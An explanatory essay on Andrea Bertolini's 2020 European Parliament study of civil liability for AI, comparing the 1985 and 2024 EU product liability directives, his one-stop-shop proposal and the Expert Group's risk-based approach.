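# Andrea Bertolini's 2020 European Parliament study "Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability"

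## What was the study asked, and why did it find product liability law inadequate?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020) is a 132-page study by Andrea Bertolini on how European law should compensate people harmed by AI systems. The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) requested it, and one of the Parliament's policy departments commissioned it. Bertolini, then an assistant professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and director of a research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, finished the manuscript in July 2020. His task was to identify the liability rules that already apply to AI and recommend better ones. The study is outside expert advice and does not necessarily represent the Parliament's official position.

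Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. It can arise on several grounds. Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally. A pedestrian hit by a cyclist must show, for example, that the cyclist carelessly rode through a red light. Contractual liability rests on an obligation that existed before the harm. If a plumber floods a customer's kitchen, the customer can rely on the plumber's duty to do the job properly. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. If a hairdryer with faulty wiring catches fire and burns its user, the manufacturer must pay even if it ran its factory with great care.

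Bertolini starts from the position that AI systems are products, artefacts of human intellect, and he sees no philosophical, technological or legal ground for giving them rights or holding them responsible. He also rejects the idea that AI opens a "responsibility gap", because in theory existing rules always lead to some human being who could be liable for an accident. The difficulty is the cost of proving the claim, since a victim may not be able to afford to identify who is liable. A carmaker, a software developer, a network operator and a driver may all have contributed to one crash, different bodies of law may apply to each of them, and the victim rarely has the knowledge to tell their contributions apart. A fault-based claim is burdensome in that situation, and a contractual claim is hard to bring against someone the victim had no contract with.

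### What a claimant must prove under the 1985 directive

If AI systems are products, the main European law on harm from them is the Product Liability Directive (PLD), Directive 85/374/EEC. Since 1985 it has made producers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It works alongside product safety law, which determines what may go on sale. Bertolini stresses that a producer who meets the safety rules can still face a claim later, because a certified model may include a faulty unit or have a danger that nobody foresaw.

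The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, considering its presentation, its reasonably expected use and when it went into circulation. Legal scholars distinguish three types of defect: manufacturing defects, where a single item departs from the intended design; design defects, where the design itself is unsafe; and information defects, where the warnings are inadequate. The producer can escape liability by proving one of several defences, for instance that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation.

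Bertolini judges this system almost entirely by whether victims receive compensation. Liability might also encourage producers to make safer products, but he agrees with the law-and-economics literature that strict liability induces no more spending on safety than fault-based liability does. He would leave safety to detailed rules that apply before sale. A reader who gives deterrence more weight could accept all his criticisms of the PLD but rank their importance differently.

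### The 2018 evaluation and the missing lawsuits

When Bertolini wrote, the official view was that the PLD worked. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018), the first full evaluation of the directive, covered 28 member states from 2000 to 2016. An outside contractor reviewed the literature, searched case databases and consulted stakeholders, and the evaluation also drew on an open public consultation. The contractor found 798 product liability claims before national courts, and the yearly number rose from 30 in 2000 to 59 in 2016. About two-thirds of the 547 cases it broke down by product concerned raw materials, pharmaceuticals, vehicles or machinery.

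In the accompanying report, *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), the Commission concluded that the PLD "continues to be an adequate tool". But it called proof of the causal link the most difficult step for an injured person, and said that it could reach no definitive conclusion on new technologies. The contractor had found only one case that specifically concerned digital technology, and it did not involve AI. A claimant in Bulgaria sought about €800 for data lost from an external hard disk, but could not prove that the data had been on the disk before the defect occurred.

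The 798 claims average fewer than two per country per year. The evaluation attributed this to most disputes ending outside court. According to the European Commission, the parties settled 46% of claims by direct negotiation and 15% through alternative dispute resolution. Another 32% ended in court and 7% in other ways, such as a settlement with an insurer.

Bertolini argues that few claims may not mean few injuries, because victims who expect to lose, or to spend more than they could win, do not sue. He also objects that the contractor interviewed a limited pool of people, mainly IT representatives, legal experts and producers, and he doubts that consumers' answers to the public consultation made up for this. Some respondents confused the PLD with the guarantee that a seller gives under consumer sales law. The contractor also did not separate the PLD's effect from that of other liability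 rules. In around 20% of cases, claimants relied mainly on the PLD but the court awarded compensation on another legal basis. That basis was contract law in 68% of those cases and general tort law, the law of civil wrongs, in 21%.

Choosing between the two explanations would require an estimate, which these data don't provide, of how many people were injured by defective products and how many of them never complained. The settlement percentages come from answers to the public consultation, and victims who gave up at once had no settlement to report. Settlements don't explain the low total either. If the 798 court claims were 32% of all disputes, there would have been only about 2,500 disputes across the whole Union in 17 years. That figure is rough, and the European Commission thought the real number of cases was probably higher. The 20% figure fits neither explanation well, because those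 claimants could not rely on the PLD as a legal basis but still sued and received compensation.

Other evidence tends to support Bertolini, at least for small and technical claims. Consumer organisations told the European Commission that victims must pay up front to prove the link between defect and damage, and that producers hold the technical information. Bertolini also points out that the cases tend to involve simple products, serious harm and business claimants, as one would expect if only large or easy claims are worth the cost of suing. This pattern is only suggestive, because medicines and machinery can cause serious injury and would probably rank high among the products in these cases anyway.

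### The replacement of the 1985 directive

The Commission proposed a new law in September 2022, together with an *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). The resulting law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is dated 23 October 2024 and applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The text first published had "after 9 December 2026", but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date one day earlier. The PLD continues only for products marketed before 9 December, so under the uncorrected wording a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither law.

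Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line with the directive that replaces the PLD. Until then the PLD remains in force, and it will govern older products for years afterwards. According to the European Commission, claims under it expire ten years after the producer put the product into circulation, so new lawsuits could begin as late as December 2036. Bertolini's criticisms therefore still apply to the law governing every car already on the road.

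### One faulty sensor under both directives

Bertolini's most frequent example is a partly self-driving car with a faulty sensor. Suppose the car fails to brake and dents the bumper of the car in front, whose owner seeks compensation from the manufacturer.

A claim under the PLD requires a defective product. The directive covers movable goods, and its drafters had tangible, mass-produced objects in mind. A camera bolted to the car clearly qualifies, but software that the car downloads later, or that runs on a remote server, might count as a service, which the directive does not cover. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case about a hospital bed that burned a patient during surgery, that the PLD does not cover a service provider who merely uses a defective product. Bertolini accepts some distinction between products and services, but sees little sense in separating software from other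 products.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software among products, as Bertolini wanted. Its preamble adds that software counts whether it sits on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity is exempt. Services as such are also exempt, but a digital service that a product needs to function, such as a continuous feed of traffic data, counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control.

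The defect can also be hard to prove. The owner of the dented car may be unable to tell whether someone installed the camera badly, so that it covered only part of the street, or whether the sensor worked but the network connection dropped, in which case the network provider would be liable instead of the carmaker. Bertolini also objects, on more theoretical grounds, that asking what safety people may reasonably expect, and what misuse the producer should have anticipated, brings fault back into a system meant to work without it. This objection is persuasive for design defects, where a court has to assess the producer's choices, but weaker for a single badly made item, which can fall short of its design however careful the producer was.

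Courts have sometimes made this step easier than Bertolini suggests. The European Commission describes a motorcyclist who was severely injured when the front brakes of a well-maintained, two-year-old motorbike seized. The appeal court held that he only had to show that a defect existed and caused the accident, not identify a specific design or manufacturing fault. But the Commission's other road case, which involved sensors, fits Bertolini's account well. A driver swerved off the road to avoid an obstacle, the car shook, and the airbag sensors registered an accident. A side airbag then struck his neck and caused a stroke. Two courts rejected his claim, a higher court overturned their rulings, and the parties settled.

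The 2024 directive keeps the test of expected safety and adds the safety that the law requires. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, its interaction with other products and its cybersecurity. The most useful passage for the sensor case is in the preamble, where the European Union states that a product that relies on internet access and fails to stay safe when the connection drops could be defective. The owner of the dented car could then argue that the manufacturer is liable whether the camera or the network failed. However, a preamble only guides interpretation, and this one states only that such a product "could" be defective.

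Even when a defect is proven, the manufacturer can escape liability through the development-risk defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Bertolini regards this as effectively a negligence standard, since it excuses a producer who kept up with the state of the art, and he thinks it defeats the purpose of strict liability. Five member states had opted out of the defence to some degree by 2018. Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, Hungary for medicines, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products of the human body.

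The legislators did not follow Bertolini on the development risk defence. The European Union's 2024 directive keeps it, lets states keep their existing opt-outs, and allows new ones only for specific categories of products, on public-interest grounds and in proportion to the aim. The defence is narrower than Bertolini describes, though. It is measured against the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, whatever the producer actually knew, which is a harder standard to meet than ordinary care. The relevant time can also extend through the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, including while it can still send software updates. The directive also limits a related defence, so a manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the cause was software under its control or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

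Bertolini is most convincing on the difficulty of proving causation. The manufacturer may argue that the car was designed to handle a broken sensor by switching off automated driving and handing control to the driver, so the sensor's failure was not a defect, and that the driver's reaction caused the crash in any case. Answering this requires an expert analysis of the car's systems, which could easily cost more than replacing a damaged bumper. The argument helps the manufacturer less when the victim is a bystander, because under both directives a third party's contribution does not reduce the producer's liability. The manufacturer would have to show that the defect played no part in the accident. The argument is stronger against a customer who was driving, because a victim's own fault can reduce or cancel the award.

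The 2024 directive leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lightens it considerably. Under the European Union's new rules, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of necessity, proportion and trade secrecy. The court must presume a defect if

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence,
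- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. According to the preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

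The owner of the dented car could present the facts of the collision and request the vehicle's sensor and control records. If the manufacturer refused, the car would be presumed defective unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If the records were inconclusive, the owner could plead technical complexity and argue that a sensor fault was the likely cause. This largely meets Bertolini's demand for a European rule on proof, a matter the PLD had left mostly to national procedure. Interpreting the records would still usually require a paid expert.

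The last obstacle is the amount at stake. The PLD compensates property damage only above €500, and only for property of a kind intended for private use and mainly used that way. An owner could not recover the cost of a €400 bumper repair or of damage to a company car. The PLD also excludes damage to the defective product itself. Bertolini finds that exclusion understandable for a hairdryer, which is worth little compared with the injuries it can cause, but not for an expensive automated car. He expects such small accidents to make up more of product liability as machines replace human drivers, because there will be no careless human to sue.

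The European Union's 2024 directive drops the €500 threshold and extends liability to cover damage to property that the owner uses partly for work, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It still excludes damage to the defective product itself, so the owner of the self-driving car would have to seek compensation for the car from the seller or under national law. Privacy infringements, which Bertolini thought the PLD wrongly left out, are not enough for a claim by themselves.

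### Uneven national rules

A victim's position under the PLD also depends on the country. The directive lets member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. Bertolini notes that Germany set its cap at €85 million, while France has none. A cap is irrelevant to an ordinary collision, but it could matter if a whole fleet had the same software fault. If 1,000 people were seriously injured, €85 million would average €85,000 each. National contract and fault-based rules also apply alongside the PLD, and they differ between countries too. Bertolini fears that such differences will split the European market, with different technologies prevailing under different rules. He bases this prediction on economic incentives and gives no market data to support it.

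The 2024 directive abolishes the caps, which are among the limits that national law may no longer impose. States may not depart from the directive in either direction unless it says so, but victims keep their claims under national contract law and fault-based liability, so courts can still award compensation on those grounds, as they did in the 20% of cases. Bertolini had called reform of the PLD advisable but insufficient, and his doubt still applies to small claims. A victim can now sue the manufacturer of the finished car for a defective component, including software, that was within its control, without working out which supplier was at fault. But she must still bear the expense of a lawsuit about a defect, even to recover the price of a bumper. Bertolini would avoid this by having the law name in advance one party who pays whether or not there was a defect.

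## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

Bertolini's proposal, which he calls the risk-management approach, places liability on the party best able to identify a risk, control and minimise it through its own choices, and manage the cost of the accidents that still happen. Managing that cost means pooling it across many people, usually through insurance. A carmaker would meet all three criteria if it tests its own braking software, can rewrite the code, and sells enough cars to insure them as a group.

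The chosen party would be strictly or even absolutely liable, and under absolute liability it would also lose most or all of its defences. Bertolini thinks a victim should receive at least part of her loss unless she alone caused it. In a July 2025 follow-up study for the same committee, Bertolini proposed allowing only one ordinary defence, force majeure, which is an extraordinary event outside the party's control, though lawmakers could consider another for accidents caused by the victim's total recklessness.

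Under what Bertolini calls a one-stop-shop, the law would name a single party in advance for each kind of technology. The victim would take the whole claim to that party, even if it remains uncertain whether that party or somebody else caused the harm.

The party that pays the victim doesn't have to bear the final loss. Suppose the carmaker compensates an injured pedestrian and then finds that a supplier's sensor failed. It can sue the supplier, which lawyers call recourse, or rely on a clause in the supply contract that divides such costs. It can cover whatever it doesn't recover by raising the price of its cars, which spreads the cost among everyone who benefits from the technology. In 2025 Bertolini added that a company that has paid many victims of one fault can seek all of those payments back from the supplier in a single lawsuit, even if no individual victim lost enough to justify suing.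 He also noted that a company can pass on more of its insurance premium when buyers are unlikely to give up the product over a higher price.

Recourse moves the dispute over who caused the accident to businesses, which are more likely to hold the technical records and can better afford experts. If they can't settle it either, the named party bears the loss.

### A pedestrian and six possible defendants

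Bertolini illustrates the problem with a partly automated car that runs over a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The pedestrian might have a claim against the car's owner, its driver, its manufacturer, the internet provider that connects it to a "smart" road, the company that runs the road's equipment, or a mobility service that supplied the car. The car's system, its internet connection or the road's equipment may have failed, or the driver may have switched on the automated mode at the wrong moment.

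If the pedestrian sues only one of the six, the court may decide that another was responsible. If she sues them all, her costs rise. In 2020 Bertolini called this situation alternative causation, in which several parties may have caused the harm and the victim cannot prove which one did. He discusses a November 2019 report in which the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies found that national laws respond in one of two ways. Either nobody is liable, because the victim has not proved any single cause, or all the parties are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole loss from any of them. Most legal systems take the second view.

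In 2025 Bertolini explained why he thinks joint liability often would not solve the pedestrian's problem. In the textbook case, two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a third hunter. Both did something dangerous, so a court can reasonably make both pay. An accident with an AI system is more like a death in the woods where nobody knows whether a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch caused it. He now calls this causal uncertainty. If the driver alone made a mistake, the internet provider did nothing that could make it liable.

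Bertolini wants the law to define the responsible party narrowly. Making everyone who controls or benefits from the system liable would not help much, because all six might fit that description. The pedestrian would again have to choose among them, and each would buy insurance against the same accident.

A real pedestrian would often be better off than the one in Bertolini's example, because traffic law has traditionally let victims claim against the driver or the owner. He is concerned that those rules will increasingly overlap with the manufacturer's liability as cars take over the driving.

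An invented example shows how much naming one strictly liable party could matter. Suppose the pedestrian lost €20,000, has a 50% chance of winning in court, and would spend €12,000 that she could not recover even if she won. Her expected gain from suing is 0.5 × €20,000 − €12,000 = −€2,000, so she would do better not to sue. Against one strictly liable party, her chance might be 95% and her costs €2,000, for an expected gain of 0.95 × €20,000 − €2,000 = €17,000. If fifty such accidents happened in a fleet of 100,000 cars, compensation would total €1 million, or €10 per car, before the insurer's own costs.

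The change matters most for modest losses. At the original odds and costs, a pedestrian with a €200,000 injury would gain €88,000 on average from a lawsuit, after costs. She would probably sue under the existing rules if she could raise the €12,000 and accept an even chance of getting nothing.

### Does liability make products safer?

Bertolini doubts that liability does much to make products safer, so he can choose who should pay based largely on what helps the victim. He relies on safety rules and companies' concern for their reputation to keep products safe. If he is wrong, making one party liable could weaken all the others' incentives to prevent harm.

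One of the studies he relies on is about small American aircraft. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used a law of 1994 that ended manufacturers' product liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. In a 2008 working-paper version, Helland and Tabarrok set out the theory in a simple model. The probability of avoiding an accident, Π, depends on the owner's effort, e, and the manufacturer's effort, q. An accident causes a loss L, and the manufacturer bears a share s of it. Each side invests in safety until a little more effort would cost as much as it saves:

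- Owner: (1 − s) × L × Πₑ = g′(e)
- Manufacturer: s × L × Π_q = C′(q)

Here Πₑ and Π_q are the gains in safety from a little more effort by each side, and g′(e) and C′(q) are the costs of that effort. A higher s gives the manufacturer more reason to invest in safety and the owner less, and no value of s gives both the full incentive.

Manufacturers and owners normally adjust to a change in liability at the same time, which makes their responses hard to separate. The 18-year limit avoided this problem. The owner loses the right to sue once the aircraft is 18 years old, but the manufacturer's effort stays fixed because it cannot redesign an aircraft it has already built. For the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from the official American registry and linked them to accident records for 1982 to 2003.

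Aircraft accidents became about 13.6% less likely once the manufacturer's liability ended, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. Owners and pilots flew somewhat less, made fewer night flights, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

Bertolini cites this research as confirmation that liability has little effect on safety. The research can't confirm this for manufacturers, because its design holds their behaviour constant and its model predicts that they would invest less if they faced less liability. The owners' response is evidence that liability rules change behaviour. The law exempted manufacturers from liability only for older aircraft, and the accident risk of those aircraft fell. Bertolini wrote in 2025 that the law had exempted manufacturers from all product liability rules and that the number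 of accidents was unchanged 20 years later.

The aviation result raises a different problem for a one-stop-shop, which is that people who are sure of compensation may take less care when they control the risk themselves. A car owner might postpone maintenance, for example. This matters less for pedestrians, who can't influence the car's software and have a strong reason to avoid being hit. The exception for reckless victims that Bertolini considered in 2025 would deal with the worst cases.

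Bertolini has better support in Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), which argues that firms would often make safe products even without liability, because harming customers costs them sales and regulators require safety anyway. But their argument also counts against Bertolini's position. They estimate that moving one dollar to a victim through the liability system costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. In a 2009 policy brief, they also wrote that accident victims often receive money from their own insurers already. They conclude that product liability is often unwarranted for widely sold products, whereas Bertolini wants more victims to receive compensation through liability.

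Bertolini's proposal addresses part of this objection, since a one-stop-shop is meant to reduce legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Both could be weak for some new AI products, and Bertolini says that safety standards for emerging technologies are underdeveloped in some fields.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the evidence did not justify such scepticism. They also objected that the cost-benefit comparison left out values such as giving injured people a way to hold a manufacturer to account. A one-stop-shop has a similar weakness. It would pay the pedestrian quickly, but she might never learn whose mistake injured her.

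In 2025 Bertolini offered two further arguments about deterrence. The first was that when a design defect in the Boeing 737 MAX airliner's flight control system caused two fatal crashes, the market reacted as soon as the news spread, long before any court could. However, the risk to Boeing's reputation did not prevent the defect, and Bertolini acknowledges in a footnote that the market can react only if information reaches the public. A faulty sensor that causes scattered minor collisions may attract no attention. His second argument was that American courts receive tens of thousands of product liability cases a year and European courts very few, although European products are surely not safer by orders of magnitude. This suggests that the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to product safety, but it does not show how companies would behave without the threat of liability.

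By contrast, the economists Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, treat deterrence as the primary goal of liability. They distinguish how carefully a party acts from how much of a risky activity it undertakes. A fault-based rule can induce enough care, but a careful party pays nothing for the remaining accidents and so has no reason to limit the activity. Strict liability gives it a reason, but may discourage useful activities. They would therefore apply strict liability to developers and to companies that run essential background services, such as cloud or navigation providers. Those who only use a system would normally be liable just for fault, unless the potential harm is severe and they have substantial control.

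On this view, "there need not be a single appropriate party", because everyone who influences the risk should have an incentive to reduce it. Bertolini's best answer is recourse, which can let the party that compensates the victim recover the money from whoever controlled the risk that led to the harm. His proposal therefore depends more on recourse working in practice than his doubts about deterrence suggest.

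### The comparison with consumer sales law

Bertolini cites the Consumer Sales and Guarantees Directive as a precedent for a one-stop-shop in European law. Under the directive, a buyer who received faulty goods could go straight to the seller for a repair, a replacement, or a full or partial refund. The seller usually had no control over the quality of the goods, but could recover the cost from the manufacturer. Bertolini regards the experience as very positive and believes that the two-year guarantee leads many people to buy in Europe even when cheaper alternatives exist elsewhere, though he gives no sales figures.

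The comparison shows that the law can direct claims to a convenient party and let businesses divide the cost afterwards, but it is much less helpful for bodily injury. A refund cannot exceed the price, which the seller knows in advance, whereas a €30,000 car can injure someone so badly that they need care for life. The buyer also has a contract with the seller, while the pedestrian may have none with any of the six defendants. In 2025 Bertolini himself noted that the sales rules fall outside the field of liability.

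The seller would also fail Bertolini's own test of control, because a shop can't redesign the sealed products it sells. It is a useful defendant because the customer can find it and it has a contract with its supplier. Li and colleagues describe an earlier period when people injured by a product could claim only from the seller, who then had to claim from the next firm in the chain, and so on up to the manufacturer. This could be slow and very expensive, and it was part of the background to the introduction of direct claims against manufacturers.

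The strict and vicarious liability rules already in national laws are closer precedents for personal injury. Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's acts, as an employer is for an employee's. Bertolini also mentions these rules, and they support his proposal better than the law on refunds does.

### When the tests conflict or the named party cannot pay

The three tests will not always select the same party. For example, a small software firm that supplies an investment program to a large bank can best find and correct errors in the code, but the bank can best insure against losses or absorb them. The tests have no order of priority, but Bertolini's emphasis on compensation suggests choosing the bank, which could then claim the money back from the firm. If the firm has few assets, the bank will recover little, and the threat of a claim will give the firm only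 a weak incentive to fix the program. The bank could protect itself by buying only from insured suppliers.

In 2025 Bertolini gave a more practical answer. Among the parties that controlled the system to provide a product or service, the defendant should be the one that last dealt with the victim. He also accepted that a law could make both the "provider" (the EU AI Act's term for those who market a system) and the "deployer" (those who use it professionally) liable. He thought the facts would normally show which of them the victim had dealt with, and he was willing to consider joint and several liability as extra protection, though allowing more than one defendant makes the rule less simple.

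Insolvency is a more serious problem for a one-stop-shop, because the victim's compensation depends on one party's finances. If the named party in the calculation above had only €200,000 and no insurance, the fifty victims would receive €4,000 each on average instead of €20,000. The right of recourse would not help them directly, since it belongs to the company. Li and colleagues note that EU policy documents propose compulsory insurance for this reason, but regard its use for new risks as open to debate.

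### Insurance, funds, caps and electronic persons

Bertolini is also cautious about compulsory insurance. Insurers need data to set premiums, but a new technology has little accident history, a small market and risks that nobody has foreseen. If insurers charge very high premiums or refuse cover, a duty to insure could keep a useful product off the market. Clear liability rules would reduce some of this uncertainty, because insurers would know which accidents their customers had to pay for.

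Where insurance is impractical, Bertolini suggests an automatic compensation fund, which would pay victims without proof of fault. Fees on producers, service providers or users could finance it, or the state could contribute. A fund would also protect victims if a single company became insolvent. But what each party paid would not depend on the risk it controlled unless fees were higher for more dangerous products.

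Such funds usually come with damage caps, which limit how much a victim can receive. In 2020 Bertolini considered caps useful alongside strict liability, since they make the worst loss easier to predict and insure. He wanted each cap to match the risks of a particular technology, and warned that a very low one might be unconstitutional where the harm affects fundamental rights. He also opposed excluding whole categories of harm, such as non-financial losses. By 2025 he had concluded that compensation should be unlimited, at least under a rule that covers very different systems. This later position fits better with his aim of full compensation, because a cap leaves the most seriously injured victims to bear the rest of their loss, but unlimited liability also makes insurance harder to obtain.

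Bertolini's most unusual tool is the "electronic person", a legal entity similar to a company. Everyone who helps provide an AI service would hold a share in the entity. The victim would claim from it, and the participants would bear the cost in proportion to their shares. Bertolini thinks this might suit software services in consultancy or financial markets, where separating the contributions of many firms is especially hard, but not driverless cars. The arrangement would not give the machine any rights. He prefers other legal tools for most, if not all, existing applications.

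An electronic person could pay victims only if its members gave it enough capital or insurance. Li and colleagues report that critics of legal personality for AI raise this funding problem and also object that the idea fails to account for human oversight. Bertolini's version keeps people and companies behind the entity, which answers much of the second objection. But among the advantages he lists for legal personality is that it can limit its members' responsibility. A victim whose loss exceeded the entity's assets would then have no one else to claim from.

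## Why make liability rules for one class of applications at a time?

A law can name one responsible party in advance only if that party is the right choice for every technology the law covers. Bertolini notes that drones usually have an operator who could pay, while most cars belong to private owners. He would rather protect a doctor who uses diagnostic software than make her liable. A single law for all three technologies would need a term broad enough to include the operator, the owner and the doctor, so victims would again face several possible defendants. He therefore wants separate rules for each class of applications, that is, technologies with similar features, uses and legal problems.

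### The problem of defining AI

Bertolini compared fourteen definitions of AI from governments, international organisations and expert bodies. The definitions differ on whether AI is a science, a technology or a system, and only four allow for AI that involves both hardware and software. Definitions that refer to human-like intelligence leave out systems that work in other ways. One of the European Commission's advisory groups instead described AI as systems that decide on the best action to reach a goal. Bertolini objects that this description covers a chess program, which needs no special law, but might leave out a system that chooses badly and is therefore more dangerous. The second part of this objection is weak, because a system can be designed to find the best action and still fail to find it.

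The meaning of "AI" also changes. Spam filters and translation programs use machine learning, but people stopped thinking of them as AI once they became familiar.

Bertolini favours separate rules because the legal problems depend on how people use a system, which even a perfect definition of AI would not change. Facial recognition raises few concerns when it unlocks a phone but serious ones when it is used for mass surveillance. A smart toothbrush and a driverless car may both learn from data, but lawmakers have hardly any reason to regulate the toothbrush. The law already has different liability rules for medical malpractice, road accidents, financial intermediaries and nuclear plants, and Bertolini sees no reason to merge them just because all these fields now use AI. A general EU law would also bring whole areas of national law under European control, which he thinks would conflict with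 the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

Regulating narrower classes of applications makes the definition problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Bertolini reports that Swedish law covers both remotely piloted and autonomous drones, Dutch law prohibits autonomous ones, and Czech law allows both but treats them separately. Lawmakers can settle such a disagreement by describing the aircraft a law covers, which is much easier than defining intelligence.

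### Technology neutrality and the small claim

Technology neutrality is the principle that one rule should apply equally to every kind of technology. It can mean that a regulator sets a target and lets companies choose how to meet it, that the same rules apply online and offline, or that the law does not favour one technology over another. It can also be a drafting method, in which lawmakers describe general features instead of naming devices so that the law lasts longer. Bertolini does not object to most of this, but he rejects the belief that a broad rule will work equally well for everything it covers.

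Bertolini's evidence is the PLD, which formally applies the same rules to a medicine and a hard drive. In his first example, an external hard drive fails, destroys its owner's data and overheats, damaging the computer. The PLD might not cover the data, and the damage to the computer may be below €500 or too small to justify a lawsuit. Sales law would entitle the owner to a new drive or a refund, but would not cover the other losses. In the second example, a faulty sensor leaves a home's air conditioning on at full power while the family is on holiday. They return to a large electricity bill and a broken cooling system, and the PLD excludes damage to the defective product itself. The third example is the car with the faulty sensor that dents the car in front.

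Bertolini accepts that claims over small losses look trivial, but argues that a company whose products cause many such losses avoids paying for them, while a more careful competitor has paid to prevent them.

These examples show that small claims often fail, but they don't show that one rule cannot cover many technologies. The same problem arises when an ordinary kettle ruins a €300 worktop. The 2024 directive is as general as the PLD, but its wider coverage would give the owner of the hard drive a claim, though perhaps not one worth taking to court. The family would still have no claim for the cooling system. Bertolini's argument is stronger for devices that are hard to investigate, because finding the cause adds expense to an already small claim.

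### The Expert Group's two levels of risk

The main alternative in 2020 was *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose members were independent advisers to the European Commission. The group found that national laws give victims basic protection, but that some features of new technologies can make it hard for victims to get compensation and can distribute the costs unfairly.

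*The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (Bertolini and Episcopo, 2021) summarises the Expert Group's solution as a two-level system. People who use a technology that poses no serious risk to others would be liable if they failed to select, operate, monitor and maintain it carefully. If the technology carries an increased risk, the operator with the most control over it would be strictly liable and might have to buy insurance. For a self-driving car, that operator could be the person using it or a company that runs the service in the background. Producers would remain liable for defects, including those that arise after sale from changes under their control.

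The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reserved strict liability for technologies that operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, considering both how often harm might occur and how severe it might be. Cars, drones and delivery robots can injure strangers. A surgical or factory robot that stays in one place endangers fewer people, and they often have other protection, such as a contract. The distinction had a basis in existing law, since several countries already had special liability rules for dangerous activities. The group agreed with Bertolini that no single solution would suit every technology.

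Bertolini nevertheless considers the test circular, because it does not specify how much harm is significant or how frequent it must be. He compares it with the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a €10,000 safety feature would prevent a €500,000 accident. If the probability of the accident is 1%, the expected loss is €5,000 and leaving out the feature is not negligent. If the probability is 3%, the expected loss is €15,000 and it is. A company with a new product rarely knows which figure is correct. (In their article, Bertolini and Episcopo print the inequality the wrong way round, but this does not affect their argument.)

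New devices have little accident history, and some change after sale, for example when a specialist firm adapts an industrial robot to a particular factory. In 2020 Bertolini noted that there was too little data even to show that automated cars were safer than human drivers. This objection weakens as a technology spreads and accidents are counted, but it remains strong for new technologies. The lack of data is also a problem for Bertolini, because the party he wants to make liable needs the same data to buy insurance at a reasonable price.

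Bertolini is also unconvinced by the group's indicators of severity. A smart-home device could start a fire that kills the residents and their guests, although it neither moves nor operates in public. Trading software can cause large financial losses, and diagnostic software can cause a patient's death. A mobile robot inside a factory meets only one of these indicators, and if movement alone led to strict liability, companies might prefer fixed robots for no good reason. He does accept one of the group's criteria, whether another compensation scheme already protects the victim.

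Bertolini also objects more broadly that risk is only one reason to legislate. Lawmakers may also want to help people with small claims, simplify overlapping rules, protect doctors from excessive litigation, or encourage useful devices such as robotic prostheses. He argues that victims of large losses already have an incentive to sue, even if they must prove fault, while victims of small losses do not. Strict liability under the Expert Group's approach would therefore help the people who need it least.

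The case for using risk is stronger than that. A badly injured person may have a strong incentive to sue but be unable to pay the experts. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to limit risky activities, as Li and colleagues point out, and that matters most when the risk is high. Bertolini and Episcopo's argument about legal certainty is more convincing. Even if the law listed every high-risk system, a doctor might use diagnostic software that was not on the list. She might not know whether it counted as a low-risk system under the special rules, and so which liability standard applied to her, until a judge decided. Listing the low-risk systems as well would solve this, but then the lists would determine which standard applied, and the general definition of risk would add little.

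The Expert Group also wanted to make claims easier to prove. Producers would have to design systems to log what they do, where appropriate and proportionate. If the log was missing or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever the log should have shown, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

Bertolini replies with the example of a man who has a robotic hand and crashes his car. The hand may have misread a nerve signal, or he may have driven carelessly. The manufacturer meets its duty by disclosing all the data, but the claimant must still find the relevant signal, show that the hand misread it, and prove that the error resulted from a defect and caused the crash. Bertolini and Episcopo suggest that the law may need to free victims from proving the defect and the causal link, while letting the producer or operator contest both. This goes further than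 the Expert Group did, but it is still a rule about who must prove what, so the two positions are closer than their criticism implies.

### Three steps and four case studies

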